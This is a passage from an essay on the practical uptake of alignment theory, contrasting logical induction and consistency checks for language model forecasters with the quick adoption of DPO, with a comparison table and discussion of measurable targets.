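Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this criterion. It combines all the possible traders into one, with suitable limits on their stakes, and each day looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. They proved that any reasoner meeting the criterion has many good properties. For example, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that an unpredictable digit of π has a particular value. But they called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses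 its resources inefficiently, and the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is.

As of 2026, engineers do not seem to have used logical inductors, though theorists have taken up the idea. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) restates it and calls it the "crown jewel" of its field. Some researchers use imaginary traders to test language models. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how far a model's forecasts contradict each other by the profit a trader could make from them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) does this with forecasts of share prices and finds that contradictions are common and often large. The 2026 paper takes the idea from Bruno de Finetti's work on betting, which Garrabrant and colleagues also drew on in 2016, so its resemblance to logical induction is not evidence that logical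 induction has reached practice.

Improving even this simpler kind of consistency does not always improve accuracy. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes adjusting a model's probabilities to remove contradictions, without further training. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on sets that paired a statement with its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on sets that paired two wordings of the same statement. The drop occurred because making the two answers agree sometimes moved both further from the truth.

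Defenders of this research expect any engineering use to come later, and perhaps indirectly. All five of the 2016 researchers worked at MIRI, which described its aim as deconfusion. On this view, logical induction succeeded if it helped people think clearly about reasoners with limited time. Defenders add that experimental researchers now study problems that theorists identified years earlier, and that mathematics costs little compared with training large models.

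This defence has some merit. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that a major obstacle was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution, so researchers listed properties that a good reasoner ought to have. One criterion now implies many of those properties, which is progress in stating the problem. But it doesn't settle whether AI developers need a solution. A commenter on *PSA* thinks theoretical alignment is in a slump because it is hard to see how it fits in with today's language models.

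### Does a measurable target predict quick uptake?

| | DPO | Automated alignment research | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2023 | August 2026 | September 2016 |
| Agreed score before the work began | Yes | Yes, for ten failures | No |
| Developers already doing the job another way | Many | Some | None |
| Cost of a first trial | Low | Moderate | No practical version to try |
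| First outside use | About five months later | Too early to tell | Theory only |

The measurable target probably helped DPO, because developers could see within days whether it worked as well as RLHF. DPO also replaced a troublesome step in work many companies were already doing, much as the Kalman filter replaced a calculation that did not suit a small computer. One clear success and one clear contrast are not enough to separate these causes.

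DPO's rivals suggest that a measurable score alone does not determine whether developers take up a method. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) needs no reference model. Developers could test both on the same tasks as DPO, yet *WildTrace* lists DPO, and not KTO or ORPO, among the three usual methods. This is weak evidence, since DPO came first and one summary does not measure how widely each method is used.

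A measurable target also lets developers adopt a method before anyone knows whether the score captures what they want. Commenters on *PSA* disagree about whether fixing today's models counts as work on aligning superintelligent ones. One describes a worry that researchers who focus on current systems will drift towards methods that work only because the models are weak. Chen and colleagues do not test whether their fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that agents cannot start work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, even though it could become dangerous in a more capable model.
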